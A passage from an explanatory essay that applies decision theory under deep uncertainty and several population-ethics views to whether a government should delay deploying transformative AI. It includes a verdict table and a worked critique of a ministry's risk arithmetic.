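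Deployment of transformative AI fits this description well. Waiting five more years might produce better safety tests and wiser institutions, or it might let a government entrench itself or a reckless developer catch up. In the earlier calculation that included future generations, waiting was better if it raised the chance of a bad lock-in by three percentage points and worse if it raised the chance by ten. Nobody has evidence that clearly favours either number.

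One reply is that officials should settle on a best guess and calculate with it, as they do for most policies. This produces a decision, but equally well-informed officials could reach opposite decisions, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

Another reply is to keep a range of probabilities. Under the *maximality rule*, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. If the range for lock-in runs from three to ten points, the government may either wait or deploy now. Even an extra benefit from waiting, such as a million lives saved, might not change this. In an essay quoted in the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen applies the rule to charitable priorities, discussing both ordinary charity and efforts to prevent extinction. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory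 that takes both the long term and our ignorance seriously while supporting the usual priorities of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources).

Counting only people alive today avoids much of the uncertainty about the effects of malaria nets, because most of the uncertain effects fall on people not yet born. It helps less with AI, because people alive today would experience many of the distant effects themselves if they lived for 1,400 years.

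Cluelessness weakens confident arguments for haste as much as confident arguments for delay. It is also a matter of degree, since evidence about how governments behave during a pause could narrow the range of estimates for lock-in. Until then, a government has some reason to prefer a delay that it reviews every year, because it can end the delay if signs of entrenchment grow. That advantage disappears if the people in charge of the review are themselves becoming entrenched.

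### Verdicts on the five-year case

The table uses the actual death rate. It also uses the original case, in which deployment ends in either extinction or success, unless the last column gives a different one.

| View | Verdict | Assumption that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of existing people | Wait, by about 1% | A death rate above about 0.95% a year, or a 1% chance of another catastrophe during the wait |
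| Equivalence view, counting deaths | Wait, by a small margin | Waiting lowers the risk by less than about 3.8 points |
| Total view | Wait | Waiting raises the chance of a bad lock-in by ten points |
| Critical-level view | Wait, if later lives are above the critical level | Many later lives fall below the level |
| Average view, including past people | Wait, if later lives are better than the average so far | Many later lives are worse than that average |
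| Strict asymmetry | Deploy now, if a long future would contain some miserable lives | Happy later lives can make up for miserable ones |
| Complaints compared one at a time | Deploy now | We may add up complaints of similar strength |
| Strong constraint against causing deaths | Wait | Forbidding deployment counts as stopping a rescuer |
| Pro-extinctionist view, adding up outcomes | Deploy now, if an empty world is good enough to outweigh the deaths | Killing is wrong whatever its results |

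Counting the rows that favour waiting would be a mistake, because some of the views overlap and they are not equally plausible. Suppose officials have a 50% credence in counting the expected years of existing people, 30% in the total view and 20% in comparing complaints one at a time. Whether they follow the most likely view or choose the option with the most credence behind it, they would wait at the actual death rate and deploy now at the high one. Weighing the views by their stakes would still favour waiting at the high rate if humanity would last more than about 6,300 years. That result requires leaving out the view about complaints, which has no obvious place on the scale. A moral parliament would probably choose the one-year wait if most of the safety gains came early.

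### Checking someone else's assessment

Suppose a ministry argues that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. It claims that waiting five years would therefore save 820 million lives, add another $8,200 trillion for the value of those lives, and protect our children's future. Four questions help to judge this argument.

1. Whose welfare counts? The 820 million are a tenth of the people alive today, but "our children's future" might also refer to people who will exist only if humanity survives. The ministry needs to say whether it counts them.
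2. Has the ministry confused the level of risk with the change in it? With a four-point fall, waiting avoids 328 million expected deaths.
3. Does any value appear twice? The $8,200 trillion is the value of the same 820 million lives at $10 million each, so it isn't an additional benefit.
4. Does the conclusion survive a change in one input? The ministry has left out up to 310 million ordinary deaths during the wait. Including them leaves an advantage of 18 million. If the risk fell only to 7%, waiting would avoid 246 million expected deaths and deploying now would come out ahead.

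The ministry could make a stronger case by openly including future generations. On the total view, a three-point fall in risk would still favour waiting if humanity would last for 100,000 years. People who reject that view would then know exactly what they were disagreeing with.
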